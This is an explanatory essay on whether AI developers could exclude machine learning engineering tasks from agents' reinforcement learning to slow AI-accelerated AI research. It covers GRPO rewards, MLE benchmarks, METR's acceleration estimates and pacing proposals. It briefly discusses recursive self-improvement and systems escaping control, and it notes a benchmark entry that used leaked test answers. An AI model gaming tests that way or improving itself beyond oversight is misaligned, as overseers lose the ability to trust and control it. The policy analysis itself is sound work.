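# Excluding machine learning engineering tasks from the reinforcement learning of AI agents

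## How reinforcement learning on agentic tasks works, and what an exclusion would remove

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make attempts like the good ones more likely. Developers of large language models first used this method to improve single answers, and now also use it to train agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a code editor. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) defines the difference formally. An episode in the older setting is a single step in which the model receives a prompt and responds. An agent instead acts, observes part of a changing situation and acts again, and it may be rewarded only at the end or also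 for progress along the way.

This training has grown quickly. A product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Trainers build specialized practice tasks for each activity they care about, partly because skill gained on one activity carries over to others only to a degree. Since each activity has its own tasks, trainers can leave one out. An exclusion rule for machine learning engineering would remove practice in running experiments on learning systems, building and tuning training pipelines, and making the code run fast, in the hope of limiting how much AI speeds up AI research.

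### From instruction to weight update

A training environment consists of an instruction, a sandbox in which the model can act, and a program that scores the outcome. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one for software engineering. The system starts a container, an isolated workspace, with a code repository that has a known bug. An agent program called OpenHands shows the model the bug report, then runs each command the model writes and returns the output, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on turns. The system then extracts the model's changes and runs tests on them. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

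A single reward says little, since a success may only mean that the task was easy. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets around this by running the same task several times and judging each rollout against the others. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

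The reward scheme of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, shows how this works on one of the tasks at issue. The researchers, at Meta, trained models on imitations of contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. A rollout earns up to 0.1 for keeping to the required format and 0.3 for a valid submission. It earns a further 0.1 for passing the median threshold, 0.2 each for the bronze and silver thresholds, and 0.1 for gold. Suppose four rollouts of one task, all in the right format, end like this:

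| Rollout | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The code crashes and leaves no valid submission | 0.1 | −1.15 |
| B | Valid submission, below the median | 0.4 | −0.23 |
| C | Valid submission, below the median | 0.4 | −0.23 |
| D | Gold | 1.0 | +1.61 |

The mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.327. The update makes the model's text in D more likely and its text in A less likely. The text in B and C becomes slightly less likely, even though both produced working submissions, because D did better. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout has the same advantage, so a poor decision in the middle of D becomes more likely along with the good ones. The algorithm excludes the sandbox's error messages and scores from the update because the model did not write them.

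For each token, the algorithm then computes the ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the old one. It maximizes $\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A)$, which removes the incentive to move $\rho$ much further than a small margin $\varepsilon$ from 1 in one update. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. In the main stage of Nemotron's training, each update used 4,096 responses, 16 for each of 256 prompts.

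If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal. Training on tasks that the model always solves is therefore wasted effort, and NVIDIA filtered out prompts that its model answered correctly every time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages in groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With pass-or-fail rewards, one success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.9, against 1.0 for a success in a group where half succeed. A rare success on a hard task therefore has a strong effect on the weights, so a modest number of well-chosen environments could plausibly matter a good deal.

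*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment, meaning the world and how it responds to actions, from the task, which adds a goal and a reward. Many tasks can share one environment. For example, a sandbox with Python and a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train models) could host a permitted data-processing job or an excluded training job. Only the instruction and the scoring program would differ, so an exclusion rule has to apply to those.

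### Experiments, pipelines and kernels

One example of an experiment is the Kaggle contest on detecting blindness. The agent receives labeled photographs of retinas, trains a classifier, and submits predictions for photographs whose labels it cannot see. A program then compares the predictions with those labels. Most of the work is deciding what to try. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built at Google and Johns Hopkins University, that changes one element of its solution at a time, retrains, and keeps the change only if the score rises by an amount the agent set in advance. On the blindness contest, it passed the silver-medal threshold after two and a half hours.

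In PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which Chen and colleagues also tested their agent, the task is to build a training pipeline. The agent receives a small language model and a target, such as school mathematics or function calling. It selects training data, designs a training method and returns the trained model, which is scored on the target. Of the tasks described here, this one most resembles the work of AI companies. The standard limit is ten hours on one H100 GPU. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the highest average among published agents, 41.8 across 28 combinations of model and target. Versions of the small models tuned by their own developers average 51.1, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat them on function calling, 94.4 to 85.0.

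A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. *Nemotron 3 Super* includes examples that contain a reference version of an operation, a slow kernel, and a profiler's log of the kernel's performance. The desired output is a faster kernel. Checking it requires comparing its results with those of the reference version and timing how long it runs.

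These examples clearly belong to the class, though its boundaries are harder to draw. They suit reinforcement learning because a program can compute the score from hidden labels, a benchmark result or a time measurement, without human involvement. The score can also vary by degree. Sixteen working classifiers will usually differ in accuracy, and a reward that tracks those differences lets the algorithm learn by comparing them. It cannot do this with sixteen bug fixes that all pass their tests, because they all earn the same reward.

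The drawback is the machine time required, because an attempt may itself train a model, perhaps several times. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds for one execution of code on their original Kaggle tasks, whereas tests in ordinary software tasks finish in seconds. The total time grows as the number of rollouts times the number of steps times the time per step. For the group of four above, with 20 steps each and code running at every step, one task's contribution to one update would take about 4.4 hours of machine time. *MLExpert* (2026) evaluates its agents with up to 3,000 steps and 12 hours on an H200 GPU per task, and sixteen rollouts that each used the full 12 hours would take 192 GPU-hours.

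Even ordinary software tasks slow down reinforcement learning. NVIDIA gave them a separate training stage because their rollouts took so long, and in the production runs that *Sandman* (2026) describes, waiting for training data took up 65 to 78 percent of the time per learning step. But long running times probably no longer keep machine learning engineering tasks out of training, as an exclusion rule would. Zhou and colleagues built tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the average execution time to 14 seconds and the time for the same group of four to about 19 minutes.

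### Measuring the skill

The most widely used measure is OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent normally has 24 hours for each contest. Its medal rate is the share of contests in which its score would have won at least bronze against the human entrants. In a contest with a thousand or more teams, bronze means a place in the top 10 percent. *MLEvolve* (2026) estimates that an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the contests in under two hours each, while 15 would take more than ten hours each. The 22 easier contests form a cheaper version called MLE-bench Lite.

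The best medal rate in October 2024 was 17 percent. Chen and colleagues report 70.7 percent within 24 hours, which matches the best earlier result they list, and 76.0 percent within 48 hours. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0 percent at a recorded cost of $3,054, compared with 73.3 percent at $38,370 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Li, Murtadha and colleagues count the highest-scoring eligible attempt on each task and decline to compare their result with the public leaderboard, so the 70.7 percent is safer to compare with earlier results.

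Both the contests and the medals are imperfect measures of an agent's skill. The leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* code repository marks its top entry, at 77.8 percent, as having used leaked test answers, and the repository lists several contests whose files give answers away. Medals also hide differences between agents. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that 150 teams share a perfect score in a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the paper's own comparison of agents, no submission won a medal in nine of the contests, so the medal rate doesn't reflect differences between agents on those nine.

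MLE-Dojo also draws on Kaggle, and its HumanRank score ranks an agent against the human competitors. Zhou and colleagues recorded a score of 54.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 62 of its tasks. In their tests, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 9.6 with one scaffold (the program that supplies a model's tools and control loop) and 37.7 with another, so comparing scores across scaffolds is close to meaningless. MLE-Dojo is used for training as well as testing, and *MLExpert* used its tasks to produce training examples.

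RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, consists of seven open-ended research engineering problems, including speeding up a kernel and running an experiment on how performance scales with model size. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR also gave the same problems to human experts for comparison.

OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. A language model grades the work against a detailed rubric, so the score depends more on that model's assessment than on direct measurement.

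KernelBench, from researchers at Stanford, tests a model's ability to write GPU kernels for 250 operations and small networks. A kernel counts only if its output is correct and it runs faster than the baseline by a chosen factor.

### Where a model can acquire the skill

An exclusion rule for reinforcement learning environments would affect only one of several training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from enormous collections that include research papers, public code and write-ups of winning Kaggle solutions. In supervised tuning, which comes next, it learns to imitate worked examples. These can include a good deal of machine learning engineering, which the rule would not remove. NVIDIA's tuning data for Nemotron included 100,000 samples of writing, repairing and speeding up kernels, some of them from an internal kernel-writing agent. *MLExpert* collected a teacher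 model's attempts at Kaggle-style tasks, also for supervised tuning.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the rule would remove rollouts on the excluded tasks and the resulting weight updates. The model would still have read about learning rates and data leaks, but it would lose the practice of choosing an experiment, seeing the result, and having the better choices reinforced. Nemotron suggests what a compliant training mix might look like. Its main stage used 21 environments covering areas such as mathematics, code, science, safety, puzzles and tool use, and later stages dealt with software bugs and human preferences. NVIDIA lists no machine learning engineering category, although some of the repositories may well contain machine learning code. Companies with closed models disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains in its training section that reinforcement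 learning teaches the model to reason, but names no environments.

The stages of training can also alternate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by alternating supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, using the best outputs of one reinforcement learning round as examples for the next round of tuning. A developer could get around a narrowly worded rule in a similar way, by training one model on the full mix of tasks, collecting its successful rollouts, and using them as tuning examples for a second model whose own reinforcement learning complied.

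An agent's performance can also improve without any change to its model's weights. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9 percent of the MLE-bench Lite contests in a single pass from a cold start, and in 77.3 percent after its scaffold had collected notes on useful skills over a longer campaign.

Learning can also continue after a model is released, most easily when the developer publishes the weights. Zhou and colleagues, who did not work for Alibaba, took Qwen3 models the company had released, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and trained them with reinforcement learning on 848 machine learning tasks.

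## The case for withholding machine learning engineering practice, and the case against

AI systems that are good at AI research help build better AI systems, which are even better at AI research. Part of that skill comes from practice during training, and the developer chooses what a model practices. Leaving machine learning engineering tasks out of training should therefore produce a model that contributes less to building its successor but stays useful for law, medicine, ordinary programming and most other work. Each step of this argument for an exclusion rule is true only to a degree.

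The middle step is the least certain. A model may pick up much of the skill from its other training, or from research papers in its pretraining data, though a developer could remove those papers separately. The conclusion also doesn't fully follow, because much of AI research is ordinary programming. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says automated AI research would require two broad abilities, software engineering (including the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth trying). An exclusion rule would leave most software engineering practice in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the AI help behind that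 increase would remain under the rule, since a model that has never practiced training other models can still write a data loader or fix a broken test.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the evaluation group behind RE-Bench, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

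The estimate rests on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the score grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

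METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, though they thought other factors played a larger part in late 2025. They also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. So the present speedup comes mainly from AI assisting human researchers.

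Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public data also provide weaker evidence of a speedup. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the difference to unreleased models. With public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Some speedup is likely, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

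Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reason. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability grows through more training compute and through better software, meaning algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same chips. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth per year. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total from 2 to 4 requires software progress to rise from 1 to 3. Software progress in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so software progress rises only with the square root of labor, and tripling it takes nine times the labor. If AI multiplies researchers' labor by $u$, the overall pace relative to the old one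 is

$$s = \frac{1+\sqrt{u}}{2}.$$

Cotra estimates that the doubling initially required a multiplier of 4 to 9, depending on the assumptions. The multiplier would have to be higher today, perhaps about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of an exclusion rule's effect. If the rule cut the multiplier from 9 to 4.5, the pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to about 1.56. Slowing it to 1.25 would require cutting the multiplier by three quarters, which a rule that left ordinary coding help untouched might not do. But the effects compound, because a model that helps less now delays the next model, which would have helped more. A modest early reduction could therefore delay progress more than the formula implies, since the formula describes only a single moment.

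Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed an early warning threshold.

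### Restricting what a model can do

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note that its author calls work in progress, appears to be the published proposal closest to an exclusion rule. "Differential" means influencing the order in which capabilities arrive. Most earlier plans for an international AI project would bring all frontier development under one body. The author objects that such a monopoly would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous.

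The author considers the ability to do AI research and development, including machine learning engineering and chip design, the most worrying capability. Once AI can fully automate that work, the author expects progress to become extremely fast. Systems that are easy to control could then quickly give way to systems that are not, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. The international project would therefore have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a threshold of total computation and aim to produce AI with certain dangerous capabilities. These are the ability to meaningfully automate machine learning research, engineering or chip design, and the ability to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

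The note describes two versions of the restriction. In the first, a company needs permission for any run above the threshold, and gets it if it is trustworthy, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the second, no one needs permission, but it is illegal to build a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. The author considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Under both, companies could keep developing and selling other kinds of AI, and governments would subsidize the helpful kinds, such as forecasting, policy analysis, and systems that help countries find mutually beneficial agreements.

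The author concedes that the restriction might not cover every sufficiently dangerous capability, and that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model until it has a prohibited capability. The author adds that these problems may be too difficult to solve, depending on how AI develops.

Both problems would also affect an exclusion rule. The second is already a practical problem for models with published weights, such as Qwen3. A company that serves its model only through its own interface has more control, unless someone steals the weights.

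One reader commented under the note that it would be difficult to draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. The note partly anticipates this objection by comparing the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law spells out every form of it. The comparison works fairly well for a rule about aims and results, which auditors can judge case by case. A rule about training tasks is more concrete, because the people who assemble a training mix have to decide on each environment, possibly thousands of them, before the run starts.

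### Restricting what people do with it

Most of the limits called for in 2026 would apply to the use of AI in AI research, not to the models' abilities. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP describes the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace the work is a good way to address those risks. IFP found empirical support for the first claim and judged that the other two rest on more qualitative arguments. It also found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a conditional version, in which analysts would specify which automated research activities could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold,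 the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power toward applications of existing AI or toward research that makes further automation safer.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wanted faster action. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, cited a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. The term here means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

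Anthropic has adopted a limit of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that the company's chief executive published on November 30, outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. The law would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to enhance future frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, during which "we will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future ones.

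Häggström, a critic of the company, finds the 14-day hold absurdly short. If six more generations of models lead to the point where people can no longer stop the process, the holds add up to a delay of 84 days, and only if no progress happens during them. That assumption is generous, since the hold covers only the new model and its predecessor can keep working. Amodei told readers that the period may grow and argued that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A fixed hold matters more as generations get shorter, because it covers a tenth of a 140-day cycle but half of a 28-day one.

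Unlike an exclusion rule, the hold can allow some uses of a model while restricting others. From the first day, Anthropic's staff can use a new model for safety research and for work unrelated to AI. An exclusion rule can't separate safety work from capabilities work, because the practice that teaches a model to improve a training pipeline is equally useful to a safety team and a capabilities team. A hold is also easy to try and to lift.

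In return, an exclusion rule has broader and longer-lasting effects. Any weakness it produces is in the weights, so it affects every copy of the model, including a stolen one, until someone trains the skill in. The weakness also doesn't depend on the conduct of employees under pressure to ship. But a developer's older models, trained on the full mix of tasks, would keep whatever skill they have. Unless the developer also retired them or limited their use, the rule would mainly prevent further gains.

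The two kinds of limit also restrict different work. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. The harmless end includes things that companies have done with AI for years, such as making the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. The other end consists of models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. An exclusion rule that covered kernels and training pipelines would keep agents from practicing work that Amodei calls mundane.

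No published proposal appears to ask developers specifically to exclude machine learning engineering tasks from reinforcement learning. Existing proposals concern what a model can do or how a company uses it. A rule about training tasks would be practical because a developer could follow it without first measuring how capable the finished model is. That is also a weakness, because the developer could comply fully while the model's research ability kept rising for other reasons.

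### What an exclusion would cost

Safety researchers also train models, run experiments and compare the results, and AI has become good at helping them. IFP cites a project where Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent over a similar period of five to seven days. A model without machine learning practice would probably do worse at this work. If an exclusion rule slowed safety research as much as everything else, the world would reach each level of capability later, but it would have done no more safety research by then than it would have done without the rule.

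A slower pace would still help, because some of the preparation for advanced AI happens at human speed. According to the Forethought note, people's intellectual abilities will not speed up much while AI does. Legislatures, regulators and companies need months or years to respond to a new capability, and a slower pace gives them that time even if safety research slows in proportion. A developer could also train a second model on the full mix and reserve it for safety work, but it would then own a model with the skill and be relying on limits on use instead of withholding the skill. The Forethought scheme avoids this by placing such models with the international project. For a single company, the harm to safety research looks real, and none of these replies removes it.

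Products would lose some of their value too. A hospital may want an agent that can train a classifier on its own scans, and a bank may want one that can tune a fraud detector. Faster kernels reduce the cost of running every AI product. The Forethought note argues that companies could still make major profits from AI that cannot do AI research. This argument supports the note's own restriction better than it supports an exclusion rule, because an agent could be excellent at training small classifiers without coming close to automating research at a frontier company. A rule that removed every machine learning environment would affect the hospital as well.

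How much customers and safety researchers lose from the exclusion depends on transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. If models learn machine learning engineering from other training anyway, the exclusion does little harm and little good. The less they learn that way, the more the exclusion tends to slow AI research, which is the intended benefit, and the more users notice the difference. Excluding only tasks that resemble the work of frontier companies, such as training pipelines for language models, might spare users some of the loss while still slowing AI research, if a developer can draw the boundary there.

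Slower AI progress also has drawbacks for everyone else. IFP warns that a decision to slow down shouldn't be taken lightly, since more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures. It also argues that a limit on automated research could still allow much faster progress than today's. Waiting to act is risky too, it argues, because if serious harms appear before governments have a careful plan, the public may demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centers.

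Companies themselves cite competition as the reason for caution about acting alone. In the simple model above, a developer whose labor multiplier fell from 9 to 4.5 would progress at 1.56 times the old rate while a rival continued at 2 times. After a year, the developer would trail by about five months of progress at the old rate. Users might switch to the rival, and the technology would arrive on the rival's schedule anyway. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then develop it first, and he holds that a safety-minded company has more influence on others when it leads. IFP asks that no policy systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

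But Amodei's theory of influence also gives a company a reason to go first. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has also accepted some delay alone, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and safeguards. It has not adopted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Häggström argues that a company heading for catastrophe should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

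A common rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of withholding these tasks, provided that each developer could check the others' training mixes. The Forethought author, who discusses a rule based on computation, expects a high threshold to leave only a handful of companies to supervise, with penalties that could include a ban on further training or prison. Countries outside the project would still have access to many advanced capabilities, which would weaken their motive to build rival industries.

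## Which training tasks count as machine learning engineering

Developers could decide whether to exclude an environment based on the subject of its code, what the agent does, what the output is useful for, or how much the practice improves a model's machine learning skill. Any of these tests can wrongly remove a task that teaches little of this skill, which needlessly deprives the model of useful practice, or wrongly keep a task that teaches a lot of it.

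### Four tests

A subject test counts a task as machine learning engineering if its code concerns learning systems. The test is easy to apply, since the name of the code repository is often enough to decide, but it removes a lot of ordinary programming. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents 2,438 training tasks made from issues that people had reported on GitHub for 11 Python projects. One of the projects is MONAI, a library for medical imaging, and one of its tasks calls for a change to a loss function, the formula whose value training reduces. An agent can make the change by reading the report, finding the right lines and running the tests, much as it would in a library for sending email, without having to choose between experiments. A task to predict hospital admissions is nominally about health care, so the subject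 test leaves it in, even though the agent may spend all its time comparing models.

Under an activity test, a task counts as machine learning engineering if the agent trains or tunes a model. Kaggle contests and training pipelines clearly qualify, and the MONAI fix doesn't. Taken literally, the test would also exclude from training a billing task in which the agent fits a straight line to twelve monthly totals, because fitting a line is a simple form of training a model. A better version counts only tasks whose reward depends on how well the trained model performs.

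The activity test's omissions are more serious. It misses tasks such as speeding up a kernel or working out why somebody else's training run failed, because the agent doesn't train anything. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. An agent can practice much of this without training anything. They cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts. A developer could build an environment in which an agent makes such predictions and is graded against the known results. The agent would be practicing research taste, but the activity test would not exclude the environment.

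Under a product test, a task counts if its output could improve AI development. This test is close to the purpose of the rule, but it covers nearly all software. Chan and colleagues count even debugging code and collecting datasets as activities of AI research, and a faster database or a better text editor also helps an AI company.

Narrowing the test to outputs that directly serve AI development no longer excludes the text editor, but it now excludes too little. A sales forecast does nothing for AI development, so the narrower test allows it, even though an agent that builds one practices the cycle of changing something, retraining and checking the score that researchers also use on larger models. The output of a training task hardly matters, because the developer discards it when the sandbox closes, whether it is a forecast or a language model, and keeps only the change to the agent's weights.

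An effect test measures the result of that change. Let $S(M)$ be a model's score on held-out machine learning tests after reinforcement learning on a mix $M$. The effect of adding a group of tasks $T$ is

$$\Delta(T) = S(M \cup T) - S(M),$$

and the group counts as machine learning engineering if $\Delta(T)$ exceeds a threshold. This catches tasks that teach the skill under another name. But it would also remove general practice in debugging or planning if that raised the scores, and a rule that removed everything useful for machine learning might leave little agentic training at all. It overlooks skills that the held-out tests don't cover, too. Kaggle contests, for instance, reveal little about keeping a training run going across thousands of chips.

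The measured effect also depends on the model and on the rest of the training mix. A task the model never solves has no effect on it, but could have a large effect on next year's model. Besides transfer, Luo and colleagues describe interference, in which competing objectives make performance worse. A group of tasks that teaches the skill could therefore show no effect if it interferes with something else in the mix.

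Detecting small effects also takes many runs. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50 percent chance of winning a medal in every one of MLE-bench's 75 contests. Their medal rates would fall within 16 percentage points of each other in 95 percent of comparisons. Shrinking that margin to one point would take about 19,200 contest attempts per model, or 256 passes through the benchmark. The real number would be lower, because some contests are reliably easy or hard, but still far too high for any developer to repeat for each environment. Hundreds of small groups of tasks could also each have an effect below the threshold and still add up to a large one. An effect test is practical only for large groups, such as all the data science tasks from one supplier.

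### Ten boundary cases

The table applies the tests to ten cases. A yes under "Product" means that kind of output would directly help a company that trains large models. The last column is a guess, because settling each row would take a separate training experiment.

| Task | Subject | Activity | Product | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix in scikit-learn or PyTorch, two machine learning libraries | Yes | No | PyTorch yes, scikit-learn barely | Small |
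| Kaggle sales forecast | Yes | Yes | No | Large |
| Data-cleaning script | No | No | Only if the data will train a large model | Small |
| Cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines | No | No | Yes | Small |
| Compiler pass, a step that rewrites a program to run faster | Only in a compiler for neural networks | No | Yes, if it speeds up model code | Some on kernel tests, little elsewhere |
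| Inference server, which runs a trained model for its users | Yes | No | Yes | Some on kernel tests, little on Kaggle contests |
| Medical imaging classifier | Yes | Yes | No | Large |
| Replication of a machine learning paper | Yes | Usually | Yes | Large |
| Evaluation suite for AI models | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Writing a training environment | Depends on the environment's topic | No | Yes | Uncertain |

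Only the paper replication task comes close to a yes in every column, and even that depends on the paper, because replicating a result in economics may involve no learning system.

The sales forecast and the medical classifier have identical entries, and they are the hardest cases. Ordinary customers want this work and frontier companies don't need the results, but training on it is the most direct way to raise a model's MLE-bench score. A developer who is concerned about the skill itself should remove these tasks. One who thinks tuning a small classifier has little to do with training a frontier model could leave them in, but would have to accept that the score will keep rising.

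The product test excludes too much if it rules out the scheduler and the compiler. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks. One is to port Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, to another programming language, and another is to build a C compiler. Any large computing business would benefit from either, so removing them would extend a rule about machine learning to infrastructure programming.

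An inference server mostly serves customers, but it also produces the rollouts in reinforcement learning, so a faster server shortens the wait for training data. Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists a challenge to write a complete inference engine for Kimi K2.5, a large language model. The agent does not train a model in this task, but it has to know in detail how such a model computes its output.

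Writing evaluation suites and training environments is easy to overlook as machine learning engineering because it looks like ordinary programming. Researchers use evaluation suites to find out which of their changes worked. An environment for teaching spreadsheet skills isn't about machine learning, but a model that writes good environments produces training material for its successor. Leaving environment writing in the training mix seems a bigger mistake than leaving in a hundred scikit-learn fixes. Removing the writing of evaluation suites also has a drawback, since safety researchers depend on them.

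A workable rule would probably combine the tests. It could count a task as machine learning engineering if the reward depends on the performance of a model that the agent trained, or on the speed of code for training or running neural networks. That would remove the forecast, the classifier, most replications and any inference server with a timed score. It would keep the bug fixes, the cleaning script, the general scheduler and the ordinary compiler pass. The rule would need to list evaluation suites and environment writing by name. The developer could then apply the effect test to the largest groups of tasks left in the mix, to find any that the rule should have covered.

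### Routine AI development and self-improvement

Policy researchers have been looking for a different boundary, between routine AI development and self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit whose *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds and develop monitoring for systems that can modify their own behavior. The institute says there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

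That approach is about what a system can change while it is running. Other writers emphasize human involvement. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. In the same article, an OpenAI employee describes AI systems that train experimental models and run experiments under human direction. This isn't yet self-improvement by Scribner's definition, however much of the work the systems do.

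Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself," 2026), a Chinese commentary, proposes a more graded scheme with five levels. The lowest, ordinary research assistance, would need no extra limits. At the second level, automatic optimization toward a fixed goal would run in isolation and keep logs. At the third, a system that proposes its own hypotheses and changes structures would face resource limits and mandatory outside testing. At the fourth, a system that carries out most of the research process would need a special license and continuous audits. At the fifth, unsupervised development of full self-improvement would be forbidden in principle.

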